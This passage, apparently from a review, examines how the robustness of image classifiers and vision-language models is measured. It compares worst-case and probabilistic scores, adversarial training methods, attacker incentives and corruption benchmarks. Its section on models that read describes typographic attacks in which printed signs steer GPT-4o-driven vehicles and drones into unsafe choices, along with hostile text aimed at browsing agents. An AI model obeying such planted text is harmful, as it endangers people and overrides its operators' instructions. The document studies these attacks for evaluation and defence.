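AT-PR runs PGD from several starting points to collect candidate adversarial examples. For each candidate, it estimates the radius of the largest surrounding ball in which every input causes an error. It then trains the network on the candidate with the largest ball. In its developers' experiments with 38 networks, AT-PR improved PR more than ordinary adversarial training did.

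Later comparisons are less clear. In PRBench, AT-PR has a PR of 97.01% at radius 0.1, against 96.59% for PGD training, and its clean accuracy is 2.5 points higher. But AT-PR takes 160 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 30 for PGD training. A simple variant of PGD training, which looks for perturbations that change the network's output probabilities the most, does about as well overall and takes 27 seconds per pass.

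The other method, PAT, comes from *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* by Zhang and colleagues and gives extreme adversarial examples less weight. It generates each example by starting from a random image and alternating between adding noise and taking a gradient step that brings the image closer to the original and raises the network's loss. This produces a random sample of harmful perturbations instead of the single worst one. PAT weights each example in proportion to e^(−β × loss).

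The next table gives their results for ResNet-18. The PR values are higher than the clean accuracies, so they too probably exclude images that the network misclassifies before any perturbation.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | PR, noise scale 0.1 | PR, noise scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, single-step attack | 87.16% | 0.01% | 88.88% | 59.91% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
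| CIFAR-10, AT-PR | 80.33% | 40.58% | 95.25% | 78.22% |
| CIFAR-10, PAT | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 54.50% | 22.48% | 89.27% | 46.90% |
| CIFAR-100, AT-PR | 52.67% | 21.48% | 89.09% | 47.64% |
| CIFAR-100, PAT | 53.54% | 17.50% | 90.77% | 59.78% |

PAT has the highest PR on both datasets and the lowest accuracy under PGD of the three methods that use strong attacks. Its inventors call the loss of worst-case robustness "nominal". On CIFAR-10, PAT's accuracy under attack is 13 points lower than the PGD-trained network's, a loss of more than a quarter of the images that network classifies correctly under attack. PAT's PR is 0.3 points higher at noise scale 0.1. The tradeoff looks better under heavy noise on CIFAR-100, where PR rises by nearly 13 points and accuracy under attack falls by five.

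The most extreme case is the single-step network, trained on adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method. Its PR at scale 0.1 is 39 points higher than with ordinary training, but PGD fools it on almost every image. Even training against an attack can therefore raise PR while leaving a network with almost no resistance to a stronger attack.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of PAT's success to the weights. This is hard to accept because, at their suggested β of 0.001, an example whose loss is 10 units higher than another's would receive only 1% less weight. When they removed the weights, PR at scale 0.1 on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.53% to 94.86%, which could be chance variation between training runs, and accuracy under PGD hardly changed. The drop in adversarial accuracy remained without the weights, so it must come mainly from how PAT generates its examples.

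### Adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

High adversarial accuracy is also a poor predictor of robustness to changes outside the perturbation set. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) studied spurious features, which correlate with a class in the training data but don't define it, such as the water that often appears behind water birds.

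They use a linear model to explain why adversarial training can make a network rely more on such features. Suppose one feature describes the object and another the background, and the two nearly always agree. The model can put a weight of 1 on the object feature, or 0.5 on each. The damage an ℓ2 attacker can do is proportional to the ℓ2 length of the weights, which is 1 in the first case and about 0.71 in the second. Relying partly on the background therefore makes the model more robust, because the attacker has to divide the same budget between two features.

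Under the ℓ∞ norm, the damage is proportional to the sum of the weights, which is 1 whether or not the model uses the background. Using the background therefore helps only if the background feature has a larger scale and so needs a smaller weight.

Moayeri and colleagues tested this on 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten trained against ℓ2 attacks and ten against ℓ∞ attacks. In one test, they used ImageNet-9, which pastes objects onto new backgrounds, to compare accuracy on backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on backgrounds from a random class. Nine of the ℓ2 networks and five of the ℓ∞ networks had a larger gap than ordinary networks. Random backgrounds cut one ℓ2 network's accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network of the same design.

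A second test used birds on land and water backgrounds. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than their ordinary counterparts when the background didn't match the bird. The evidence of harm is thus strong for ℓ2 training but weak for ℓ∞ training, which most of the leading robust models use.

The effect depends on what changes in the image. On ImageNet-C, where noise and blur affect object and background alike, the adversarially trained networks kept about the same proportion of their ordinary accuracy as standard ones. They kept a smaller proportion on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects in unfamiliar settings. The photographs also vary in viewpoint and in how the objects are rotated, so backgrounds may not account for the whole difference.

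In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that usually matched their class. Networks trained on these images had higher accuracy under attack when the tint matched the class more often, as long as the test images had the tint too. High adversarial accuracy can therefore depend partly on a clue that is missing once the model is deployed.

Later work has tried to reduce this reliance. Zhang et al. (2025), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*, found a similar bias in a newer form of adversarial training. They corrected it by directing the network's attention back to the foreground, and report better generalisation and state-of-the-art robustness on CIFAR and ImageNet. Neither PR nor adversarial accuracy would reveal this problem, but assessors can check a particular model for it by swapping the backgrounds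 of their own test images.

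## Do deployed vision systems face attackers, and what do attackers do?

The case for replacing worst-case tests with distributional ones is strongest where nobody is trying to make a model fail. Whether anyone is trying depends more on the deployment than on the model. The same classifier may face constant attacks when it filters uploads to a social network but none when it sorts someone's holiday photographs.

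### Who gains from an error?

The table sorts common uses of vision models by who would benefit from a mistake. The entries are rough judgements, and operators in the same row can differ a lot.

| Use | Who could gain | What they can change | Cost of trying again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face and document checks | Impostors, people barred from a site | Their appearance or their document | High if a guard is present, low on a stolen phone |
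| Content moderation | People posting pirated or banned material | The whole file | Very low |
| Surveillance | People who want to avoid recognition | Clothing, disguise, route | High, and they may never learn whether it worked |
| Driving | Vandals, or someone targeting a vehicle | Signs and objects near the road | Moderate |
| Medical imaging | Someone who bills for treatment | Stored images, with inside access | Depends on audits |
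| Industrial inspection | A supplier of faulty parts | The surface of the part | A rejected batch |

Assuming an attacker is most clearly justified for moderation systems, because the person who uploads a file controls all of it, loses little when a filter blocks it, and can see whether the next version gets through.

Factory inspection systems usually face no attackers, because a company gains nothing by fooling the camera that checks its own products. But a supplier that wants to pass off bad parts has a reason to fool a buyer's camera. Medical images normally travel from the scanner to the hospital's software, so an outsider would have to break into the network to alter them, but an insider might profit from a false finding.

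It is harder to say whether self-driving cars face attackers. Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone has much financial motive to fool the cars, but people damage road signs without being paid to.

### What attackers are free to change

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked what restrictions real attackers face. One of the authors was Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to invent the fast gradient sign method. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules: the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a norm ball. They compared those rules with five kinds of freedom an attacker might have:

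- The attacker must start from a given image, and nobody may be able to notice the change.
- The attacker starts from a given image but may change it in any way that preserves its content. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers will put up with it.
- The attacker may present anything that looks genuine to a person. A visitor on a list of banned faces can use any disguise that the guards don't notice.
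- The attacker may submit anything that carries a particular content. A spammer can build a picture from scratch as long as it shows the advertisement.
- The attacker may submit anything at all, for example to unlock a stolen phone when nobody is watching.

Gilmer and colleagues gave examples of the last four, several of which are already common. They could not find a compelling example of an attacker who needs to make unnoticeable changes. A subtle change may be easier to deny or take longer to detect, but an attacker who can't make a subtle change will use an obvious one.

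Gilmer and colleagues' best-known example is the stop sign. Other researchers had designed markings that made a classifier misread it. But anyone who wants cars to miss the sign, they point out, can put a bag over it or knock it down, which works in any light and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Wind knocks signs down too, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that resistance to imperceptible changes would be worth more errors on ordinary signs.

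This is a strong objection to treating adversarial accuracy in a norm ball as a measure of security. It isn't a reason to prefer random noise, though, because most of these attackers have more freedom than the norm ball allows. The objection also has less force for uploaded files than for road signs, because someone who uploads a picture controls every pixel. They can apply a tiny perturbation, so a model that fails on one has a weakness they could exploit.

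Gilmer and colleagues also distinguish attackers by who moves first. If an attacker uses a fixed method that doesn't depend on the defender's model, the method defines a distribution of inputs. The defender can collect samples from it, train on them and measure how often the model fails, so a distributional score suits this case well. If the attacker can study the finished model and adjust, no fixed distribution describes the inputs the model will face. Much of the disagreement over the two kinds of test is therefore about whether attackers adapt to the model, which can't be inferred from their presence alone.

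### What the records show

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, for attacks of the kind researchers study. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients.

They then got data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to recognise phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords or card numbers. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks.

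*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reuses 100 pages from this research, all of which got past the company's detector. It shows one with a strange background pattern and another with a blurry logo. The researchers had to infer the attackers' strategy from the pages, so nobody can be sure that the attackers made these changes to fool the detector.

The model is also rarely an attacker's only obstacle. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, in which several layers combine machine learning with other techniques. The outer layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that send many queries, and few events reach the deep learning at the bottom. The system doesn't respond immediately, so an attacker gets poor feedback. A model with low adversarial accuracy may be adequate inside such a system, but the operator couldn't tell that from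 its score alone.

The absence of recorded gradient attacks is limited evidence that attackers don't use them. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, combined earlier reports with newly collected ones and found only 32 AI security incidents. They note that published reports leave out crucial information about the company and the application. Someone whose picture slips past a filter has no reason to report it, and the operator may never find out. Apruzzese and colleagues answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

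The phishing data show that attackers exist in large numbers and that simple methods often suffice. Apruzzese and colleagues explain that attackers use the cheapest method that works. By the same reasoning, attackers might turn to more sophisticated methods once defenders have blocked the cheap ones, so past incidents are a poor guide to the attacks a better-defended system will face.

### How much access do outsiders have?

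Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). They asked who could query the participants' systems, read the outputs and obtain the model. An attacker who follows the gradient directly needs the model and the ability to submit inputs, and only 4.1% of participants gave outsiders both. 34.6% let outsiders submit inputs, with or without access to the model, which is enough for an attacker who learns from the system's answers.

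These figures describe opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks. They also cover AI systems of every kind, and the participants came mostly from companies in Europe and North America. Exposure may be larger, since 48.1% of participants said they take someone else's model and train it further on their own data. Anyone who can download the original model can look for weaknesses in it and try them on the adapted version. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed only 12 professionals and found that concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. An operator's lack of concern is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

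Grosse and colleagues also asked how many queries an outsider could make. About 37% of participants allowed none, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% or so set no limit. These limits matter a great deal when a model relies on a low failure rate for defence, because each extra query gives an attacker another chance to find a failure.

### Why a low failure rate doesn't stop someone who can retry

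Suppose each attempt to fool a model succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. After k attempts,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An image that only just passes ProbAcc at the common tolerance of 0.01 has about the same chance of being misclassified at least once in 100 random attempts. To guard against a persistent attacker, a defender would have to divide the tolerance by the number of attempts the attacker can make.

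If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so the cost or risk of an attempt matters as much as its chance of success. If an upload costs one cent, a one in 10,000 chance costs about $100 to exploit. At a border gate, where a failed attempt may bring a guard over, even a one in 100 chance of success could be low enough to deter attackers.

This calculation needs some care with average PR, because failures may be concentrated in a few images. Suppose 1% of images have an error probability of 1% and the rest never fail. The average error probability is again one in 10,000. An attacker limited to one randomly chosen image has only about a 1% chance of success, even after 10,000 attempts, because that image will probably never fail. An attacker who can submit a new image each time still has a 63% chance. Choosing the starting image, which attackers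 can't do under the standard rules, can therefore help them more than perturbing it.

All of this assumes the attacker guesses at random. An attacker who learns from each answer needs far fewer attempts. Grosse and colleagues compared published attacks that use only a model's outputs. Two needed fewer than 100 queries, eight needed between 100 and 1,000, and one needed more. People can also search using only their knowledge of the field, as two teams did in a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, which Apruzzese and colleagues examined. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608.

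A limit of 100 queries therefore protects well against random guessing when each guess has a one in 10,000 chance of success, but two of those published attacks could still finish within the limit. PR can't show how quickly a search would succeed.

### Tests on production cars

Most physical attacks on road-sign recognition have come from researchers who tested models of their own choosing. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) tried such attacks on four production cars. It tested 30 combinations of attack and target, three times each. Two combinations (6.67%) succeeded, compared with a success rate of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

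One reason is that the cars' software keeps a sign in memory once it has detected it, even if later frames no longer show the sign. To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore defeat the detector throughout the car's approach. Suppose the approach takes 30 frames, the attack has an independent 90% chance of working on each frame, and a single detection is enough to store the sign. The attack then hides the sign in only about 4% of approaches (0.9^30).

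Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. Under the same assumptions, a fake that works on 10% of frames would be detected at least once in 96% of approaches. Errors in successive frames are rarely independent, so the real difference between the per-frame and per-approach rates is probably smaller, but the calculation shows why a per-frame score can greatly overstate or understate an attack's effect on the whole system.

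The study is good evidence that published success rates overstate the danger to cars on sale. The 6.67% figure is the share of combinations that succeeded, not the chance that an attack on a given car works. An attacker who owns the same model as the target can find a working combination in private and then use it on the road, so the 28 combinations that failed do little to protect the owners of a vulnerable car. The attacks also came from earlier research, and one designed for a particular car might do better.

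### Models that read

Attackers have an easier method against vision-language models, which take pictures and text together. Many of these models can read text in a picture, so misleading words in the scene may override what the rest of the picture shows. Researchers call this a typographic attack.

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) used nine smartphones to take 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. Each model had to choose between the object and the word on the note. For comparison, the researchers covered the writing on each note with the note's own colour and tested the models again.

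| Model | Accuracy, writing covered | Accuracy, writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-type models. Random guessing between two options would score 50%, so the CLIP model in the table chose the written word far more often than chance would explain. The LLaVA models use the same CLIP network to process pictures, and the results suggest that a larger language model can make up for much of the CLIP network's weakness.

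GPT-4o looks almost immune in this test, but it did badly against signs that an attacker had optimised. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used it to control a small robotic vehicle that had another vehicle directly in its path. It gave the command to drive on in 4% of cases without an attack, 88% with a printed sign on the other vehicle, and 93% with the sign to one side. For the open model InternVL, the figures were 17%, 54% and 42%. In a simulated landing, a drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris when there was no sign, but a sign diverted it to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs.

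The tasks differ, so the two GPT-4o results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest the same gap that separates PR from adversarial accuracy. Westerhoff and colleagues used words unrelated to the object, without searching for the most damaging ones, and averaged the results. Burbano and colleagues searched over both the words and their appearance. An operator who relied on the sticky-note score would have greatly underestimated the effect of a sign found by such a search.

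Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the robot's task and written instructions and can practise on the model beforehand. They tested two general-purpose models that were not trained specifically for driving and are now well behind the best available. Their figures are therefore weak evidence about any current commercial vehicle.

A printed sign also calls for a different worst-case formula. In the standard one, the attacker picks a new perturbation for every image. Someone who puts up a sign has to choose it before the camera takes its pictures, so the maximum moves outside the average:

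fixed-sign loss = maximum over signs s of [ average over (x, y) of L(f(x with s in the scene), y) ]

This loss can't exceed the per-image worst case, and it may be much lower. Burbano and colleagues measured the difference on the drone-landing task with GPT-4o. Signs made for individual images succeeded on 84% of those images, while signs made to work across many images succeeded on 73%, so the per-image attack overstated what the attacker could do in those scenes. On new images, the individual signs did worse, succeeding on 48% compared with 71% for the general ones.

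Three papers from 2026 examine attacks on other machines and other kinds of harm. *Not What You Asked For* tests printed stickers against household robots. *Reading Between the Pixels* points out that AI agents browsing the web can encounter hostile text on a page, where an attacker needs no physical access, and that vulnerability varies substantially between models. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* studies text that makes a robot's model reason for too long. A correct answer that comes too late can be dangerous on a moving robot, but neither adversarial accuracy nor PR counts it as a failure.

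### Do AI tools make attacks cheaper?

Attackers can use AI models too. Burbano and colleagues had GPT-4 write the candidate phrases for their signs, and they needed only paid access to GPT and one desktop computer with a professional graphics card. They found that the choice of words mattered more than the design. On a task where a drone tracks a vehicle, well-chosen words on a plain sign fooled GPT-4o 87% of the time, and optimising the sign's appearance raised this only to 92%. Appearance made a bigger difference for the drone landing, where optimising it raised success from 26% to 73%.

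Asking a language model for an attack and using the first answer works less well. SceneTAP, an earlier method, has a model plan both the text and its position in the scene. In the comparison by Burbano and colleagues, it succeeded on only 6% of landing images with GPT-4o. The more successful attack got its advantage from trying many candidates and keeping the best, which AI makes easier to automate. Text-to-image models can also help attackers. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues, uses them to attack road sign recognition.

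These experiments make it likely that an attacker now needs less skill. They don't show how much time or money a criminal would save, and researchers have rarely measured that for any attack. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour.

### Testing the attacks people would use

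An advocate of distributional evaluation can accept the argument about repeated attempts and still reject the norm ball. If attackers crop videos, cover signs and write notes, an assessor should test those actions, and tiny pixel changes would be as irrelevant as random noise.

A sticky note with a word on it changes a small part of the image by far more than 8/255, so the altered image lies outside the usual ℓ∞ ball. Random pixel noise will almost never spell a word. So neither adversarial accuracy within the ball nor probabilistic robustness (PR) under uniform noise can replace testing with notes.

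Norm-bounded tests also tend to assume too much access. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, attacked six models that compare satellite images from two dates and label what has changed on the ground. In their main tests, the attacker knows the model and can alter the stored images. Perturbations designed on one model were considerably weaker against another. This weaker result is closer to the real risk from an outsider who can't obtain the model. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, such outsiders greatly outnumbered those with full access.

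An assessor who replaces the norm ball with realistic changes still has to decide whether to draw notes and signs at random or search for the worst ones. Random draws are adequate if the attacker uses a fixed method and can't observe the results, as when people leave misleading text in a scene without knowing which model will read it. If the attacker can practise on the model, only a search gives a fair idea of the danger. The search should respect the attacker's limits, such as having to print one sign that works from many views or stop after 100 queries.

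A catalogue of realistic attacks goes out of date. Written notes, for example, were hardly a threat until some classifiers could read. An operator of a moderation filter or an identity check should therefore expect to update the tests as attackers change their methods, and should include a norm-bounded attack wherever outsiders can submit image files directly. A factory that photographs its own products has no such reason to prefer adversarial accuracy to a failure rate if outsiders can't reach the parts, the camera or the files.

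## Can the right distribution of perturbations be specified?

A factory that prefers a failure rate to adversarial accuracy still has to decide how many test images should be dim, noisy or out of focus, and how badly. The score is only as relevant as those decisions. Assessors often borrow them from a benchmark, whose developers picked the conditions and their weights without knowing where anyone would install the model.

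### The weights inside ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C with programs that imitate 15 types of corruption. Three are kinds of noise, four are blurs, four are weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four are digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). They ran each program at five severities on ImageNet's validation photographs, which produced 75 altered versions of the set.

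For each corruption type, a model's error rates over the five severities are added up and divided by the same total for AlexNet, an older network. The division adjusts for some types being harder than others. The mean of the 15 ratios, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error (mCE). The network ResNet-50 scored 76.7, so averaged over the types it made about 77% as many errors as AlexNet.

"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" defines corruption robustness using a probability for each corruption, meant to approximate its real-world frequency. But the paper doesn't measure those frequencies, and its metric, mean corruption error (mCE), weights all 15 corruption types equally. Frosted glass blur counts as much as JPEG compression, which affects far more photographs. Dividing a model's errors on each type by AlexNet's also shifts the weights, because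 an extra error raises mCE more on the types where AlexNet made few.

Two other networks from the original results show how the weights can decide a ranking. Relative to AlexNet, VGG-19 has an error of 75 in fog and 90 under motion blur, while ResNet-18 has 78 and 87. Suppose a camera meets only these two conditions, and a share w of its images are foggy:

score = w × (error in fog) + (1 − w) × (error under motion blur)

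| Share of foggy images | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.0 | 78.0 | VGG-19 |
| 80% | 78.0 | 79.8 | VGG-19 |
| 50% | 82.5 | 82.5 | tie |
| 20% | 87.0 | 85.2 | ResNet-18 |
| 0% | 90.0 | 87.0 | ResNet-18 |

ResNet-18 has the better mCE, 84.7 against 88.9, but an operator in a foggy port should prefer VGG-19. (In actual error rates the tie may not fall at exactly one half, since AlexNet's errors in the two conditions may differ.)

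### Equal weights in current benchmarks

The gaps between those two networks are small, but recent benchmarks contain much larger gaps. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Its overall score weights 22 types of perturbation equally. Ten affect the camera images and two affect the objects in the scene, so vision makes up 45% of the score and the scene 9%.

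The model with the best overall score, π0.5, completed 62.68% of perturbed tasks, and TBD-VLA came second with 59.50%. Under motion blur, π0.5 completed only about 33% and TBD-VLA about 65%. Choosing π0.5 for its overall score would be a bad mistake for an operator whose robot moves its camera quickly. Chen and colleagues say they chose uniform weights to make comparisons transparent and reproducible. They recommend looking at the separate results, because a deployment with frequent communication delays may have different priorities from one with poor visibility.

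Driving models show the same instability. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) ranked 11 of them on clean images and again under nine corruptions. Noise hardly changed the order, but under snow 17 of the 55 pairs swapped places. One model rose from seventh to second, and another fell from sixth to last.

A mean over many conditions can also hide a few severe failures. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests nine vision-language models on 42 corruptions at three severities, plus seven on-off changes such as flipping the image. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the picture, 27 to 38 of the 42 low-severity corruptions, depending on the model, lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The worst low-severity corruption lowered it by up to 10.8 points.

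A loss of 10.8 points on one corruption adds only about 0.26 points to the mean loss when all 42 corruptions are weighted equally. But if an operator's own software applies that corruption to every image, the operator loses the full 10.8 points. This is plausible because some of the most damaging changes in the benchmark came from resizing images, which many systems do routinely. Enlarging and geometric distortion caused losses of up to 34 points at higher severities.

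The severity labels are a poor guide to harm. Low-severity glass blur lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points, while a high-severity reduction in brightness lowered them by 1.6. An assessor might reasonably give mild corruptions more weight because they are more common, but can't assume they are harmless. The relationship between severity and harm also depends on the task. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test that relies more on reasoning, the share of low-severity corruptions that were harmless ranged from 29% to 95% across models.

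### Does simulated damage predict real damage?

Weighting perturbations correctly doesn't help much if simulated fog affects models differently from real fog. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared synthetic and natural changes using 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. Its natural test sets contain only unaltered photographs, and one of them, ImageNetV2, is a reproduction of the original ImageNet test set.

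More accurate models tend to do better on every test set, so the team measured what accuracy alone doesn't explain:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − accuracy expected from the ordinary test score

A model's effective robustness to synthetic corruptions, averaged over corruption types, correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For PGD attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Training on much more data helped most, but at best it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

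This is strong evidence against treating a corruption average as a general measure of robustness, but weaker evidence about fog or noise in particular, because ImageNetV2 isn't a collection of foggy or noisy pictures. Taori and colleagues also found that some individual corruptions predicted natural shifts much better than others, though none did so consistently.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, using both synthetic corruptions and photographs taken in real snow, fog, rain and night. The models' mean scores over 15 types of synthetic corruption correlated at 0.759 with their scores on the real photographs, and the researchers conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models. They did not subtract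 the effect of ordinary accuracy, and this omission probably explains much of the difference from the 2020 result.

The individual conditions were far less consistent:

| Synthetic condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The mean score across corruptions may be a decent proxy for real-world performance, but an operator who reweights the benchmark mostly toward synthetic fog is relying on one of the worst proxies in the table.

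One likely reason is how benchmarks generate weather effects. According to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), benchmarks typically use simplified approximations with fixed settings for each severity level. Researchers in driving and remote sensing more often simulate the physics, for example by making fog thicken with distance.

### Models trained on web-scale data

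Most of the models in the 2020 study were trained on ImageNet's curated photographs, but many current models are trained on images scraped from the web, including many that are blurred, noisy or compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION, a large dataset of web images. They argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests how models trained on such data handle unfamiliar corruptions, and that models like CLIP may score better because they saw similar corruptions in training.

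LAION-C replaces ImageNet-C's distortions with six that web images rarely contain, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles of other pictures. Across 58 models, scores had levelled off on ImageNet-C but varied widely on LAION-C. The best models matched or beat the best human participants.

This objection to ImageNet-C may not matter to someone choosing a model to install, because a model that learned to handle blur from blurred training images still handles blur. The replacement is useful for studying how models handle unexpected inputs, but its distortions are artificial by design, so its average result gives very little information about how often a deployed camera will cause an error.

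Training on web images doesn't guarantee robustness to noise either. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) compared networks of almost identical design and found that the CLIP versions tended to rank lower once the images contained noise. Changing only the constants used to rescale pixel values improved the CLIP versions. An assessor should therefore test a model with the exact preprocessing it will use when deployed.

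*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison of simulated and real weather. It tests 23 open models with questions about driving videos with artificial rain, snow, fog or darkness, and about videos recorded in those conditions. Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) scored 3.4 to 7.0 points higher than the similarly sized Cosmos-Reason2 in all four artificial conditions, but 5.2 to 7.4 points lower in all four real ones.

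The real videos show different scenes and come with different questions, so the artificial weather may not have caused the reversal. The overall order of the models is also fairly similar on the two sets. Across the 23 models, total scores on the synthetic and real sets have a correlation of about 0.87, calculated from the published results. Synthetic tests can separate strong models from weak ones but look unreliable for choosing between two good ones.

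A training experiment in the same paper avoids part of the problem because it compares versions of a single model. Training Qwen3.5-9B on synthetic videos raised its accuracy on real ones from 76.7% to 81.1%, so training on artificial damage was useful. But two other training runs scored 87.4% and 87.3% on held-out synthetic questions, and 75.0% and 81.8% on real videos. The run that did worse on real videos used larger training steps, and He and colleagues suspect that it fitted the synthetic conditions too closely. An operator with only the synthetic scores would have had no reason to prefer either version.

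### Worst-case tests involve choices too

A worst-case test doesn't require probabilities, but the assessor still has to choose a norm, a radius and a set of images. Scionis and colleagues found that model rankings can change with the radius, and that a model that resists perturbations under one norm may fail under another.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tests whether resistance to the usual attack carries over to attacks that a developer didn't train against. It uses six such attacks: perturbations under the ℓ1 norm, elastic warping, changes to JPEG-encoded data, a striped pattern called Gabor noise, and fog and snow that an algorithm adjusts to cause errors. For each attack, a model's score is its accuracy across six attack strengths, as a percentage of the accuracy that adversarial training against that same attack can reach. A score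 of 100 means that the model does as well as models trained for that attack.

The table shows their results for networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks of increasing size on 100 ImageNet classes.

| Training radius | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Mean score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
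| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Any of this training is much better than none. But from 4/255 to 16/255, the ℓ∞ score rises by 17 points while the mean for unforeseen attacks falls by almost five. A developer who optimises the standard worst-case score can therefore make a model weaker on average against other attacks. The mean in the last column has the same flaw as mCE, because it gives six attacks equal weight without basing those weights on a deployment.

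Scoring a model by its worst result across attacks, instead of its mean, removes the need to weight the attacks. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested leading CIFAR-10 models under several norms and found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness. It also cites an earlier benchmark, MultiRobustBench, which ran nine attacks at 20 strengths on 16 models. When only the most damaging attack counted, the models did worse than random guessing.

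A score that low does little to help an operator choose between models. To get a more useful score, evaluators have to exclude the attacks and strengths that seem implausible, which means they must again judge how likely each one is.

Adversarial accuracy also depends on which photographs the attacker starts from. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked 706 models on ordinary test images, images from other sources and images with ImageNet-C's corruptions. They also tried unforeseen attacks on the ordinary images. The next table gives the average loss of adversarial accuracy in percentage points.

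| Models trained for | Shifted images | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ attacks | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 attacks | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ attacks | 27 | 22 |

The CIFAR-10 models in the first row lost 30 points in fog and 32 points when the contrast changed. The model with the highest adversarial accuracy on ordinary images scored 70.76% on those images and 44.49% on shifted ones. An operator who took 70.76% as the minimum for a camera in bad weather would badly overestimate its robustness.

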